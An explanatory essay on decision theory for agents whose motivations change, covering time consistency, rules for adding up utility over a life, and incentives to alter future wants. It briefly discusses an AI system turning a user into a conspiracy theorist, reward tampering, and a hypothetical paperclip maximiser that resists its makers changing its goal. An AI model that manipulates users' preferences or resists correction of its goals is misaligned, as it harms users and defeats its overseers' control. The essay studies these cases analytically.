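# Consistent motivation: agents that satisfy their future motivations, and the adding up of utility over a lifetime

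## What is a motivation that changes over time?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. For most of the field's history, theorists assumed that an agent's wants stay the same, and much of the mathematics of planning still rests on that assumption. But real agents' wants change, and some agents can foresee the change. A twenty-year-old student who expects to care less about travel and more about a steady income at forty has to decide how much those later wants should count now. The problem of consistent motivation is whether such an agent can aim to satisfy its future wants without also gaining by changing them, and whether it can do this while adding up utility over its whole life.

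### Utility functions

A preference compares two things. The agent either wants one more than the other or wants both equally. A utility function, usually written U, turns these comparisons into numbers. In *Preference Change* (2023), an introduction to the subject, Strohmaier and Messerli state that the agent likes A at least as much as B if and only if U(A) is at least as large as U(B). The numbers also show how strong a preference is, which matters when the agent is uncertain about the outcome. In their example of a university application, applying and getting in is worth 20, applying and being rejected is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. If the applicant thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of getting in, applying has an expected utility (the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities) of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2. She should apply, because this is higher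 than the utility of not applying.

Suppose that a month later she no longer wants to. She may have heard that her chances of getting in are only 30 per cent, which lowers the expected utility to −1. Or she may have lost some interest in the degree, so that getting in is now worth only 10 to her and the expected utility is −2 if her chances are unchanged. The two cases look alike from outside, but only the loss of interest is a change in her utility function.

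An agent's motivation at a given time is the utility function it uses to rank outcomes at that time. Its motivation path is the sequence of motivations it has over its life. A later self is the same agent at a later time, with whatever motivation it has then. The term "later self" is not meant as a claim about personal identity.

### Histories, states and policies

The applicant makes only one choice, but a life involves many, and theorists usually describe this series of choices as an exchange between the agent and its environment. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which the agent takes an action at each step and the environment returns a percept, which is what the agent observes next. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action for every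 history the agent might have.

Many writers replace the history with a state, a description of the present situation that contains everything relevant to the outcome of each action. For someone saving money, the state might be her age, her bank balance and whether she has a job. Putting aside 200 is an action, and "save a tenth of my pay in any month when I have work" is a policy. A plan is the course of action she settles on in advance. Where chance plays a part, a complete plan has to be a policy, because she cannot know which situations she will meet.

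Utility can attach to two different things in this picture. A utility function over whole histories gives a single number to a complete life. A momentary utility function (the literature says "instantaneous") gives a number to each step, and a figure for the life comes only from combining the steps. Economists mostly combine them by weighted addition, in a form that Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, traces to Paul Samuelson's work of 1937. For consumption c₁, c₂ and c₃ in three successive periods it reads

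U(c₁, c₂, c₃) = u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃),

where u is momentary utility and δ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later periods count for less.

A function over whole histories can represent preferences that this sum cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that many people would rather have a living standard that rises over their working life than one that falls. Suppose one career pays 30, 40 and 50 thousand in successive periods, and another pays 50, 40 and 30. The sum never ranks the rising career higher, because each term depends only on the income of its own period and earlier periods weigh more. Everitt and colleagues allow momentary utility at each step to depend on the history up to that step, so the sum can represent many of the preferences it otherwise could not. For example, this year's pay can count for more if it exceeds last year's.

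### Four things that people call a change of preference

A shopper buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. After getting new information, she stops believing this and switches brands. Her belief about how to get healthy teeth has changed, but her motivation hasn't, because she still wants them.

A man who wants breakfast at eight, and eats it, does not want another at half past. His situation has changed, but his taste has not. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a study of AI systems that serve people whose preferences shift, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider it debatable whether a case like this involves any change in what the person wants. It does not if the outcomes are described fully enough. At both times, the man prefers to eat breakfast if his stomach is empty and to skip it if his stomach is full.

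The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who wants a decent retirement and always plans to save, but who prefers one more trivial indulgence each time the moment to save arrives. In January she ranks saving in June above spending in June, but when June comes she reverses the ranking, although she has learned nothing new and her options are the ones she foresaw. As June approached, she gave it more weight relative to her old age.

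Finally, a person's tastes themselves can change. A woman who used to like one brand of mustard best now prefers another, even though she has learned nothing new about either and the meal is the same.

Only the saver and the mustard eater have undergone a change of motivation, because only they rank the same fully described outcomes differently at different times. Shefrin notes that change can enter a lifetime utility function at either of two places, the momentary function or the function that evaluates the whole profile. The mustard eater's momentary function has changed. The saver's may be just what it was, with only the weights on different periods shifting. (Some ways of weighting the future never produce such reversals; it depends on the shape of the weights.)

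These kinds of change can be hard to tell apart. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses all pleasure in company after a letter brings news of a death. Information caused the change, but it gave her no reason to think parties worse than she had believed. It altered what she likes, so they count this as a change in a fundamental preference, one that rests on no other preference. Someone who first tries oysters at forty and loves them may have acquired a taste or may have discovered one she already had. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) develops a theory of such discovery, in which people learn some of their own tastes by sampling and never learn others. Anyone who has to infer wants from behaviour will have trouble separating the categories at all. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning what a person wants pick up hunger,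 mood, belief and taste together, so they prefer to speak of a person's "cognitive state".

### One timeless utility function, or one for each time

If a fuller description of the outcome makes the apparent change in motivation disappear in the breakfast case, perhaps it would do so in every case. Stigler and Becker (1977) built a research programme on a similar idea in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, do not change from year to year and are the same for everybody.

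A person may like good music more the more she hears of it. In Stigler and Becker's model, she values music appreciation, which she produces from listening time and skill. Listening adds to her skill, so a later hour yields more appreciation than an earlier one did. She then consumes more appreciation, just as people buy more of a good when its price drops. Her utility function, defined over appreciation and other goods, stays the same throughout. Heroin has the opposite effect. The user values euphoria, and each dose means that later euphoria takes more heroin to produce. If the user gives up little enough euphoria in response, heroin use rises while euphoria falls.

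Their reason was mainly methodological. Explaining behaviour by a shift in taste ends the inquiry, whereas an economist who rules out such shifts will keep looking for hidden changes in prices and incomes. They granted that the thesis cannot be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its results. Economists have largely adopted the form of their approach, though not the doctrine behind it. According to *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), they have usually responded to unstable preferences by adding arguments, such as habits or social status, to the utility function.

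Other writers attach a date to the utility function and let it vary. Robert Strotz, whose 1956 article Shefrin treats as the founding work on changing utility, thought it contrary to ordinary observation that a person should evaluate tradeoffs at seventy exactly as at twenty. Strohmaier and Messerli take preferences to be mental states realised by the nervous system. Heroin interferes with that system, so they argue it would be surprising if it left every basic preference intact. They also answer the argument that unchanging preferences give a simpler explanation. That explanation has to assume a stock of "euphoric capital" and a conveniently inelastic demand, and past some point it is simpler to admit that the taste changed. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whom they quote, add that if every change of preference were really a response to new information, an agent would need beliefs and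 preferences over a vastly enlarged set of alternatives, which is hard to believe of any real person.

These objections seem strong against the timeless function as an account of how people work, but such a function can always be used to describe behaviour. Everitt and colleagues show this briefly for an agent that cannot modify itself. Any policy is optimal for a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, whose twitching maximises some utility function.

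Carroll and colleagues prove a result aimed directly at changing motivations. Their construction goes as follows.

1. Start with a problem in which the function that evaluates each step can change, and choose any rule U that scores complete histories, where a history now includes the record of the changing motivations.
2. Enlarge the state so that it contains the whole history so far.
3. Pay nothing at any step except the last, and there pay U of the completed history.

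The result is an ordinary planning problem with one fixed reward function and the same optimal policies as the original. Bill Hibbard makes a similar reduction in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). His agent has a pool of utility functions and assigns them probabilities based on its history, but a single unchanging function can replace the pool.

These arguments depend heavily on the freedom to enlarge the domain. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei consider only consumption of a single good, and look for special conditions under which an unchanging utility can represent the plan of a consumer whose tastes change.

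However rich the domain of U is, somebody still has to choose U. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob today values each showing at −100 and each step without one at 10. After one showing he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further showing at 100. If U scores each step by Bob's outlook at that step, three steps with a showing at each total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If U scores every step by Bob's outlook today, they total −300. Leaving him alone totals 30 either way. Both versions of U are valid timeless functions, with Bob's outlook included in the state, but a showing at every step is the best policy under the first and the worst under the second.

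So the timeless description hides which utility comes from a change in motivation. The total of 100 includes 200 that Bob gets only because he came to value what he had disliked, and a single function doesn't distinguish this from utility he might have had from getting what he already wanted. The total would be the same if Bob had picked the material himself, knowing what it would do to him. A time-indexed description at least records which motivation each number belongs to, so we can ask whether an agent gains by changing what it will want.

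But it does not answer the question. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same mathematics, in which Diana does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise when she is tired, but welcomes the nudges once she is energised. Many people would protect Bob but nudge Diana, and if they are right to treat the two differently, the reason cannot lie in the mathematics.

### Serving, ignoring, blocking and replacing later wants

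The online discussion *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* illustrates the difficulty with an everyday example. The original poster would rather give cake to someone who likes it than to someone who does not. By the same reasoning, it seems better to make someone who hates cake like it before giving them a slice than to just give them the slice. It also seems better to make one's future self like cake if that future self will be given some. The poster finds this conclusion distressing and cannot see where the reasoning goes wrong.

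One contributor replies with a counterexample. If you knew that someone would rewire your brain tonight to make you want to commit mass murder, you would warn somebody, not buy knives today for your later self to use. Another contributor considers a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If its makers told it that they would change its goal in a year or two, it would try to stop them. If it failed, it would try to bind its later self to go on making paperclips, or make as many as it could before its goal changed.

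The contributor who gave the knives example suggests a way to keep both intuitions: what counts is what you care about now, which may include having your later desires met. That would explain why a person happily stocks the mustard she expects to prefer next year but resists the rewiring. On this view, later wants count only if the agent cares about them now, so an agent with no such concern, like the paperclip machine, has no obligation to its later self. Much of the dispute is about whether that is acceptable. The question is whether an agent that foresees wanting different things may serve those wants, ignore them, block them, or replace them with others.

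## What makes an agent consistently motivated?

A woman loves playing the piano but knows that by tomorrow she will love painting instead. Today she can ignore the change and practise the piano, or prepare for it by buying paints. She can also use hypnosis to keep her current taste, or take a pill that will replace her later taste and make her content with anything.

### The piano and the paints

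The table gives each option's utility for today and for tomorrow. Tomorrow's events are valued in three ways: by her motivation today, by the motivation she will have tomorrow by default (if she does nothing to alter it), and by the motivation she will actually have tomorrow after taking that option.

| Option | Today | Tomorrow, by today's motivation | Tomorrow, by the default motivation | Tomorrow, by the actual motivation |
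|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy paints | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the pill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Lock in today's taste | 3 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

If she practises today, she has a pleasant day. Tomorrow she plays for a while, since she has just practised the piece, then gives up and doodles on the back of the score. A piano lover would value that second day at 8 and a painter at 2. If she shops for paints, today is dull, but the painter gets what she wants. If she takes the pill, she spends tomorrow staring at a wall and enjoys it enormously, though neither a pianist nor a painter would value it. If she undergoes the hypnosis, she still has some time to play today, and tomorrow she plays wholeheartedly all day.

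To add up the two days, write xₜ(a) for what happens on day t under option a, and u(x, m) for the momentary utility of x to someone with motivation m. Her motivation now is m₁, her default motivation on day t is dₜ, and the motivation she will actually have on day t after option a is mₜ(a). Three rules then differ only in the motivation they use:

- Present-motivation rule: Σₜ u(xₜ(a), m₁)
- Fixed-path rule, with the default path held fixed: Σₜ u(xₜ(a), dₜ)
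- Own-time rule: Σₜ u(xₜ(a), mₜ(a))

| Option | Present-motivation rule | Fixed-path rule | Own-time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Buy paints | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Take the pill | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Lock in today's taste | 13 | 5 | 13 |

Locking in comes first under the present-motivation rule, buying paints under the fixed-path rule, and the pill under the own-time rule. The fixed-path and own-time rules differ only on the pill and the hypnosis, because the other options, practising and buying paints, don't change what she will want. Without the pill, locking in would also come first under the own-time rule, by 13 to 11.

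All three rules have counterparts in the literature on AI systems that serve people. Carroll and colleagues call them initial reward, natural shifts reward and real-time reward, and see some merit in each. Real-time reward lets the person judge each moment as they live it. Initial reward seems at first to remove any incentive to change the person's wants, because the changed wants never enter the score. Natural shifts reward uses the wants the person would have had without the system, so it leaves room for people to develop. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, including one that scores the whole history by the motivation held at the end.

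The present-motivation rule recommends hypnosis only if the woman foresees what her later self will do. Practising yields 8 tomorrow instead of 10 because her later self stops playing early, and hypnosis prevents that. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of agent that score the future by their current reward function. One takes into account that its later selves may pursue something else, which gives it a reason to preserve its current function, while the other ignores this and has no such reason. A woman who overlooked the coming change would expect to play all day tomorrow anyway, so she would see no point in hypnosis. In their paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction between "realistic" and "ignorant" agents, and they call an agent that follows the own-time rule "hedonistic".

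### Three conditions

"Consistently motivated agent" is not a standard term. At least three conditions could give it a meaning.

1. Plan agreement. Let Vₜ(p) be the value the agent puts on plan p at time t, and let p be the plan with the highest V₁. Then at every later time t that the plan reaches, Vₜ(p) ≥ Vₜ(q) for every plan q that is identical to p up to that time. In words, later selves carry on the plan because they also think it best.
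2. No alteration incentive. Let V₁(a) be the value the agent puts on option a. Let V₁\*(a) be the value it would put on a if a left later motivation on its default path and otherwise worked as usual. Then for any two options, V₁(a) ≥ V₁(b) exactly when V₁\*(a) ≥ V₁\*(b). In words, the ranking of actions stays the same if we cut their effect on later motivation.
3. No change of motivation. After the option the agent takes, mₜ(a) = m₁ at every time t.

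The difference V₁(a) − V₁\*(a) is the alteration incentive of option a. The second condition allows such an incentive if it is too small to change the order of the options.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an idea closely related to the second condition. He considers machines that learn their values from people. Such a machine has a motive to manipulate what it will learn, because some lessons are better than others according to the values it already has. His remedy is an "indifferent" agent, which has no such motive.

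Carroll and colleagues define an incentive to influence differently. They compare the path a person's wants take under the system's policy with the path they would take if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if the two paths differ under every optimal policy. This test detects a change in wants, but not whether the policy is attractive because of that change. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but would come to hate the life if he took it up. An assistant that scores everything by his initial wants will push him into poetry, and his wants will change as a result. Their definition counts this as an incentive for influence. But if the aversion is only a by-product, removing it would leave poetry just as good by his initial wants, so the alteration incentive is zero. Both definitions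 cover the woman's hypnosis, which moves her wants off the default path and is attractive only for that reason.

### No condition guarantees another

The woman who takes the pill meets plan agreement because tomorrow she will be content with anything, so no alternative will look better to her than what she had planned. But she has a large alteration incentive. If the pill did not work, she would wake up wanting to paint, with no paints and no practice, and her day would presumably be worth no more to her than the 2 she would get after practising. The pill's total under the own-time rule would then fall from 14 to at most 2, and the paints would rank first.

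The woman who locks in today's taste has no change of motivation, and she also meets plan agreement, since she will still love the piano tomorrow. But her choice depends on an alteration incentive. If the hypnosis failed, she would play reluctantly tomorrow, with less rehearsal than if she had practised all day today. By today's taste, playing that way is worth at most 8, so her total would be at most 11, less than the 12 she would get from practising.

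Neither woman will complain afterwards, which is a general difficulty with asking later selves for their approval. Carroll and colleagues discuss Bob, whom an AI system turns into a conspiracy theorist. They note that continuing to ask Bob what he wants would not necessarily help, because once converted he may ask to stay as he is.

Someone can also disagree with her later self without being able to change what that self wants. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, mention a person who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on future rewards falls steeply at first and more gently later, produces such reversals. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that several common discount functions make an agent change its plan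 over time. If none of a hyperbolic discounter's options affects her later motivation, cutting the effect of her options on that motivation changes nothing, so she has no alteration incentive. But she doesn't wait for the $110 as she had planned, so she fails plan agreement.

An agent whose motivation never changes usually agrees with itself over time, but there are exceptions. Suppose a courier carrying plates wants to arrive as early as she can, as long as the expected number of broken plates doesn't exceed one. A coin toss will decide her route. If it lands heads, she has a smooth road and no choice to make. If it lands tails, she can take a fast road that breaks two plates or a slow one that breaks none. Before the toss, she plans to take the fast road if the coin lands tails, because the expected breakage is ½ × 2 = 1, which is within the limit. Once the coin has landed tails, the fast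 road would break two plates, so she applies the same rule and takes the slow one.

The courier violates a principle that Bowling and colleagues call Sequential Consistency, which requires an agent that prefers one continuation of a possible history to another to keep that preference once the history has become certain. They show that the principle follows from the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the gambles are otherwise alike. They also note that planning under a constraint on expected cost, as the courier does, violates the principle. Some theorists reject Independence, but Bowling and colleagues think Sequential Consistency is much harder to give up. If the courier kept to the fast road after tails, her reason would be the plates she might have carried safely on a road she is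 not on.

So none of the three conditions implies either of the others. A consistently motivated agent is one that meets plan agreement and has no alteration incentive. The woman who follows the fixed-path rule and buys paints does both, at least in this example. Tomorrow she will be glad to paint. If we cut the effects on motivation, a failed pill totals at most 2 and failed hypnosis at most 5, so the order is still paints, practice, hypnosis, pill. (How far this extends to other cases depends on which path she holds fixed.)

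The definition doesn't require an agent's motivations to stay the same, and that requirement would be a poor substitute for the other two conditions. It would exclude the woman who buys paints, because her taste changes, and admit the woman who has herself hypnotised so that her taste won't change.

### What counts as carrying on a plan

Plan agreement is a form of what economists call time consistency. Several definitions of time consistency have been published, and they all start from the same idea. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe time inconsistency as changing one's mind about the next step even though the plan already allowed for what has happened. Someone who planned a picnic only for good weather is not being inconsistent when they cancel it because of rain.

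Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, assumes there is no uncertainty, so any change of plan must come from the agent. His consumer spreads her capital over her remaining life and may revise her plan at any date. She is time consistent if the consumption she plans for age s is the same whatever the date t at which she plans it. Following Strotz, he requires this for every interest rate and every starting level of capital, so it isn't enough for her plans to agree under one particular budget.

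Drouhin then asks which additive utility functions pass. Let v(c, s, t) be the value that the consumer, deciding at date t, puts on consuming c at age s. He proves that she is time consistent if and only if

v(c, s, t) = α(t)w(c, s) + γ(s, t).

The factor α(t) multiplies the value of every age equally, and γ(s, t) does not depend on how much she consumes, so neither affects her choices. Her choices therefore depend only on w(c, s), which can vary with age in any way but not with the date of decision. This means that changing tastes are compatible with time consistency. In the piano example, tomorrow's painting is worth 10 under the fixed-path rule whether she evaluates it today or tomorrow. Under the present-motivation rule, it is worth 1 if she evaluates it today and 10 if she lets her taste change and evaluates it tomorrow. The theorem excludes this kind of dependence on the date of decision.

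Economists long confused time consistency with two other properties, stationarity and time invariance. Someone's preferences are stationary if, at a single decision date, her preference between two dated rewards stays the same when both are moved earlier or later by the same interval. They are time invariant if her preference stays the same when the decision date moves along with the rewards. As Drouhin recounts, Halevy (2015) showed in *Time Consistency* that any two of the three properties imply the third. Under the fixed-path rule, the piano lover's preferences have only time consistency. She would rather play than paint today, but would rather paint than play tomorrow, so her preferences are not stationary. When tomorrow comes, she will prefer to paint that same day, so they are not time invariant. They are time consistent because her preference for painting tomorrow will not change when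 tomorrow comes.

*Time consistency and stationarity* makes the same point with a drinker whose preferences about wine depend on the day. He and his future self agree about whether to have wine on day ten. According to the essay, time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

The distinction matters when interpreting experiments on real people. Halevy had subjects choose between smaller rewards sooner and larger ones later, using a design that could identify each property separately. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent subjects also had stationary preferences. Using stationarity as a test of consistency would therefore have misclassified many people in both directions. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal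 choice*, find a similar confusion in the claim that a society will generally be time inconsistent unless one member dictates its preferences. They argue that a society without such a dictator cannot have stationary preferences, but can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance.

A much weaker definition comes from finance. In *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, Cohen and Elliott (2009) let an investor choose the best policy at each date from those that her past choices have left open. Her choices are time consistent if, at each date, the policy she ends up following is worth as much to her as the one she thought best at that date. If every available policy is "buy and hold", she picks her shares at the start and can never trade again, so she is automatically consistent. Cohen and Elliott acknowledge this as a disadvantage. Their definition does not ensure that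 today's decisions will make the investor happy later.

This would be a serious gap in an account of consistent motivation. Suppose the piano lover pays a friend to lock her in the music room tomorrow with nothing to draw or paint with. She will play all day because she can do nothing else. Her taste will still change to painting as expected, since the lock does not affect it, so there is no alteration incentive. On the weak definition she would also meet plan agreement, so she would count as consistently motivated despite completely disregarding her later wants.

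Cohen and Elliott also prove a theorem that suggests a remedy. They show that requiring consistency for every possible set of policies, not just the set the investor has, is equivalent to a condition on her values at different dates. If two policies coincide up to time t, and she is certain at t to value the first at least as highly as the second, then she must also do so at every earlier date. The woman in the music room violates this condition because her later self prefers painting to playing and her earlier self does not.

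The test is too strict, however, if it applies to every pair of plans, because even the woman who buys paints would fail it. If she took the pill, her later self would not care whether she painted or stared at the wall, but her earlier self, scoring by the default path, would care a great deal. She never takes the pill, so this disagreement never arises, and it seems wrong to count it against her. Plan agreement should therefore apply only at the points her chosen plan reaches. At those points, it should cover every continuation that is open, or that would be open if she had not removed it merely to stop herself from choosing it. The word "merely" matters because nearly every choice rules something out. She can't spend the same money on both paints and sheet music, but she did not buy the paints to keep herself away from the piano.

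Another way to get later selves to carry on a plan is to plan only what they will accept. Cohen and Elliott attribute this approach to a line of economic work, including Strotz's, that treats a life as a game between successive selves. The agent picks the best strategy from which no later self will gain by departing. The formal definition in the paper by Everitt, Leike and Hutter is similar. It requires the policy to pick the best action after every possible history, assuming the agent will go on following that policy. This works if one value function applies throughout, but if values differ from one time to the next, selves that merely put up with each other can meet the requirement. The piano lover could plan to practise today and then, tomorrow, to play for a while and doodle, because she knows that is what she will do. Her forecast is accurate, but the two selves still disagree, since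 her earlier self wishes she would keep playing. Plan agreement therefore requires the plan to be the best of all plans, not just the best of those that later selves will tolerate.

Some changes of plan involve no conflict. Cohen and Elliott call a policy "dependable" if, whenever the agent later departs from it, the result is at least as good by the standards she had when she adopted it. They have in mind an investor who can examine only some policies at a time and may later find a better one. If she does, she abandons her plan, but her earlier self would have welcomed the change. The definition of plan agreement above assumes that the agent can survey all its options from the start, which rules out such discoveries. Dependability is probably the better standard for an agent with limited foresight.

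Even strict plan agreement leaves open how much later wants should count. Suppose the piano lover follows the fixed-path rule but multiplies tomorrow's utility by a weight w. Practising is then worth 4 + 2w and buying paints 1 + 10w, so she buys paints only if w exceeds 0.375. With a weight of 0.1 she practises, and tomorrow her later self, short of paints, makes the best of the day by a painter's standards, as she planned. She has no alteration incentive. At a weight of zero, plan agreement would hold only because every plan for tomorrow was equally good to her. A consistently motivated agent must therefore give its later motivations some positive weight, but the two conditions do not determine how much. They also do not establish that a pianist's 1 and a painter's 10 are on the same scale, which the total of 11 for the paints assumes.

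## Can utility be added up over a lifetime?

The piano lover's totals covered only two days. For a whole life, let xₜ again be what happens in period t and dₜ the motivation the agent expects to have then, and give each period a weight wₜ. Under the fixed-path rule, her lifetime utility is

Σₜ wₜ u(xₜ, dₜ).

If time runs continuously, u becomes a rate, such as utility per year, and the sum over a life of length T becomes an integral:

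∫₀ᵀ w(t) u(x(t), d(t)) dt.

Suppose the student who expects to lose interest in travel would get 10 units of utility a year from it at first, falling steadily to zero over forty years, while a settled life would give her 5 a year throughout. If all years have equal weight, forty years of travel total 200, and so do forty settled years. Twenty years of travel followed by twenty settled years total 150 + 100 = 250, which is the most she can get. If she judged every year by today's motivation, each year of travel would be worth 10, so she would never settle down.

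The calculation assumes that her tenth year of travel adds the same amount of utility whatever she does in the other years, and that a unit of utility is the same size at sixty as at twenty.

### Separability

Economists call the independence of one period from the others separability. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) defines a set of periods as separable if the agent's ranking of what happens in them stays the same whatever happens in the other periods, provided the other periods are identical in all the options compared. If lifetime utility is a sum of the utilities of each period, every set of periods is separable. For example, when two lives differ only in their first two years, the later years add the same amount to both totals and so don't affect which life ranks higher.

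It is harder to show that an agent with separable preferences must rank lives by a sum. The economist Tjalling Koopmans did this for an infinite series of periods. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, he started with a ranking of whole programmes of consumption and derived the period utilities and the discount factor from it, whereas the usual method starts with a utility for each period and adds them up. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Koopmans aimed to show that impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, follows from simple postulates about such a ranking, at least for broad classes of programmes.

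Koopmans never stated which programmes the ranking covered, and his axioms turned out to imply that utility is bounded, which he had not foreseen. Bleichrodt and colleagues repaired both faults. Write (α, β, x) for a programme that gives α in the first period, β in the second and the series x after that. Their two main axioms are:

- Initial-tradeoff independence: (α, β, x) is at least as good as (γ, δ, x) if and only if (α, β, y) is at least as good as (γ, δ, y).
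- Stationarity: (α, x) is at least as good as (α, y) if and only if x is at least as good as y.

Given some technical conditions, including that the very remote future matters little, the axioms hold if and only if the agent ranks programmes by Σₜ ρᵗ⁻¹u(xₜ), with ρ between 0 and 1. Initial-tradeoff independence concerns only the first two periods, but stationarity extends it to later ones. If two programmes are the same in the first period, stationarity lets us drop that period and move the rest one period earlier without changing their ranking.

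But stationarity also requires every period to have the same u, so this theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose tastes will change, such as the piano lover. An older additive model, published by Gérard Debreu in 1960, doesn't assume stationarity and lets each period have its own function. *Preferences Between Continuous Streams of Events* (Harvey and Østerdal, 2005) uses this model to derive the integral, which Samuelson had assumed in 1937. The derivation goes roughly as follows.

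1. Divide a bounded stretch of time into intervals and consider only streams that are constant within each. Assume that if two streams coincide during some interval, replacing the shared part with another shared part never changes which stream is better. This is separability again, and with some standard conditions it yields Debreu's sum.
2. Assume that if an improvement from a to b is worth as much to the agent as one from b to c in one interval, measured by what she would give up elsewhere, then the same is true in every other interval. The function v that evaluates outcomes is now the same throughout, and only the weights differ.
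3. Approximate streams that vary continuously by streams with finer and finer steps. The sum becomes ∫ a(t)v(x(t)) dt, where a(t) is the weight on time t.

An agent ranks streams by such an integral if and only if she satisfies the conditions. Harvey and Østerdal (2011) remark in *Discounting Models for Outcomes over Continuous Time* that it is surprising nobody had derived this form long before.

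A change of taste invalidates step 2 but not step 1. At twenty, going from no trips a year to two may matter as much to the student as going from two to six, while at sixty she may want only two. She can still rank lives by a sum over years, with a different function for each year. The integral at the start of this section goes beyond what Harvey and Østerdal prove, because its momentary function changes with time. Single instants also add nothing to any integral. One of Harvey and Østerdal's conditions makes two streams equally good if they differ at only a finite number of moments, so finishing a novel adds nothing to a life unless it makes some stretch of time better.

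The own-time rule's ranking of events is not separable, even though the rule also looks like a sum. If the piano lover takes the pill today, staring at a wall tomorrow will suit her as well as painting would, but if she doesn't, painting will be far better. So the ranking of tomorrow's events depends on what she does today. Counting her motivation as part of each day's outcome would restore separability, but, as in Bob's case, someone would still have to decide how good it is to be content to stare at a wall.

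### When the shape of a life matters

A weighted sum can represent some preferences about order. If the weights on the three periods are 1, 2 and 3, the rising career of 30, 40 and 50 thousand beats the falling one by 260 to 220. Separability allows rising weights, although Koopmans's axioms rule them out.

Adding up utility over a lifetime becomes a problem when the value of one period depends on the periods next to it. Suppose someone dislikes sudden drops in income. She prefers 30, 40, 50 to 40, 30, 50, because the income rises smoothly. But she prefers 40, 30, 20 to 30, 40, 20, because the decline is gentler. In a sum, the third period's term cancels in each comparison, so 30 then 40 would have to be better than 40 then 30 in the first comparison and worse in the second. No sum can therefore represent her preferences, whatever weights or utility functions it uses.

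Letting each year's utility depend on the year before, so that a rise in pay counts for extra, for example, would accommodate her. This would not be enough for someone who values a life in which late success redeems early failure. The last year's utility would have to depend on all the earlier years, so it could already measure the value of the whole life, and there would be no need to add the other years' utilities to it.

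How common such preferences are is partly an empirical question. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the usual independence assumptions exclude this kind of dependence between periods. He cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue that found "little empirical support" for discounted additive utility as an account of human behaviour. Pitis does not count this against discounting as a standard for rational agents, since people are often irrational. That seems fair, but disliking sudden drops is not obviously irrational.

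### A common scale for different motivations

Now suppose that separability holds. The piano lover's totals were 4 + 2 = 6 for practising and 1 + 10 = 11 for buying paints. If we multiply her later utility function by 0.3, the painter's day with paints is worth 3 and her day without them 0.6. She still prefers the paints and would accept and refuse the same gambles, so the new function describes her as well as the old one did. But practising now has the higher total, at 4.6 against 4 for buying paints.

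Multiplying the later self's utility function by 0.3 has the same effect on the totals as giving tomorrow a weight of 0.3. So saying that an agent gives her later self "equal weight" means little until we know how the two selves' units of utility compare.

Koopmans's method avoids this problem by deriving the period utilities from one ranking of whole lives, so the agent's own tradeoffs between periods determine their relative sizes. But these utilities measure how much she cares now about painting tomorrow, not how much she will care about it tomorrow, which she needs to know if she wants to satisfy her later motivations.

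### Pettigrew's average over selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew compares a person whose values change to a group that has to make a joint decision, with her past, present and future selves as its members. His main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values self-direction enough that police work would frustrate her now, but she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. At present she gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to give police work 10 and conservation 1. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same.

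For each way the world might turn out, Pettigrew takes a weighted average of the utilities that Aneri's past, present and future selves in that world give to it. He then weights these averages by her present probabilities, adds them up, and recommends the option with the highest total. He argues that a later self could fairly complain if Aneri ignored what she will want, but not if Aneri used her best estimate of the facts. If her past selves get no weight, her present self gets α and her future self gets 1 − α, then police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should therefore join the police if α is below 5/7.

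This sum adds up the utilities of selves rather than moments. Each self evaluates the whole outcome, so Aneri at forty can care about the shape of her entire career. Pettigrew therefore does not need to assume that a life is separable, but he does need a common scale for the different selves' utilities.

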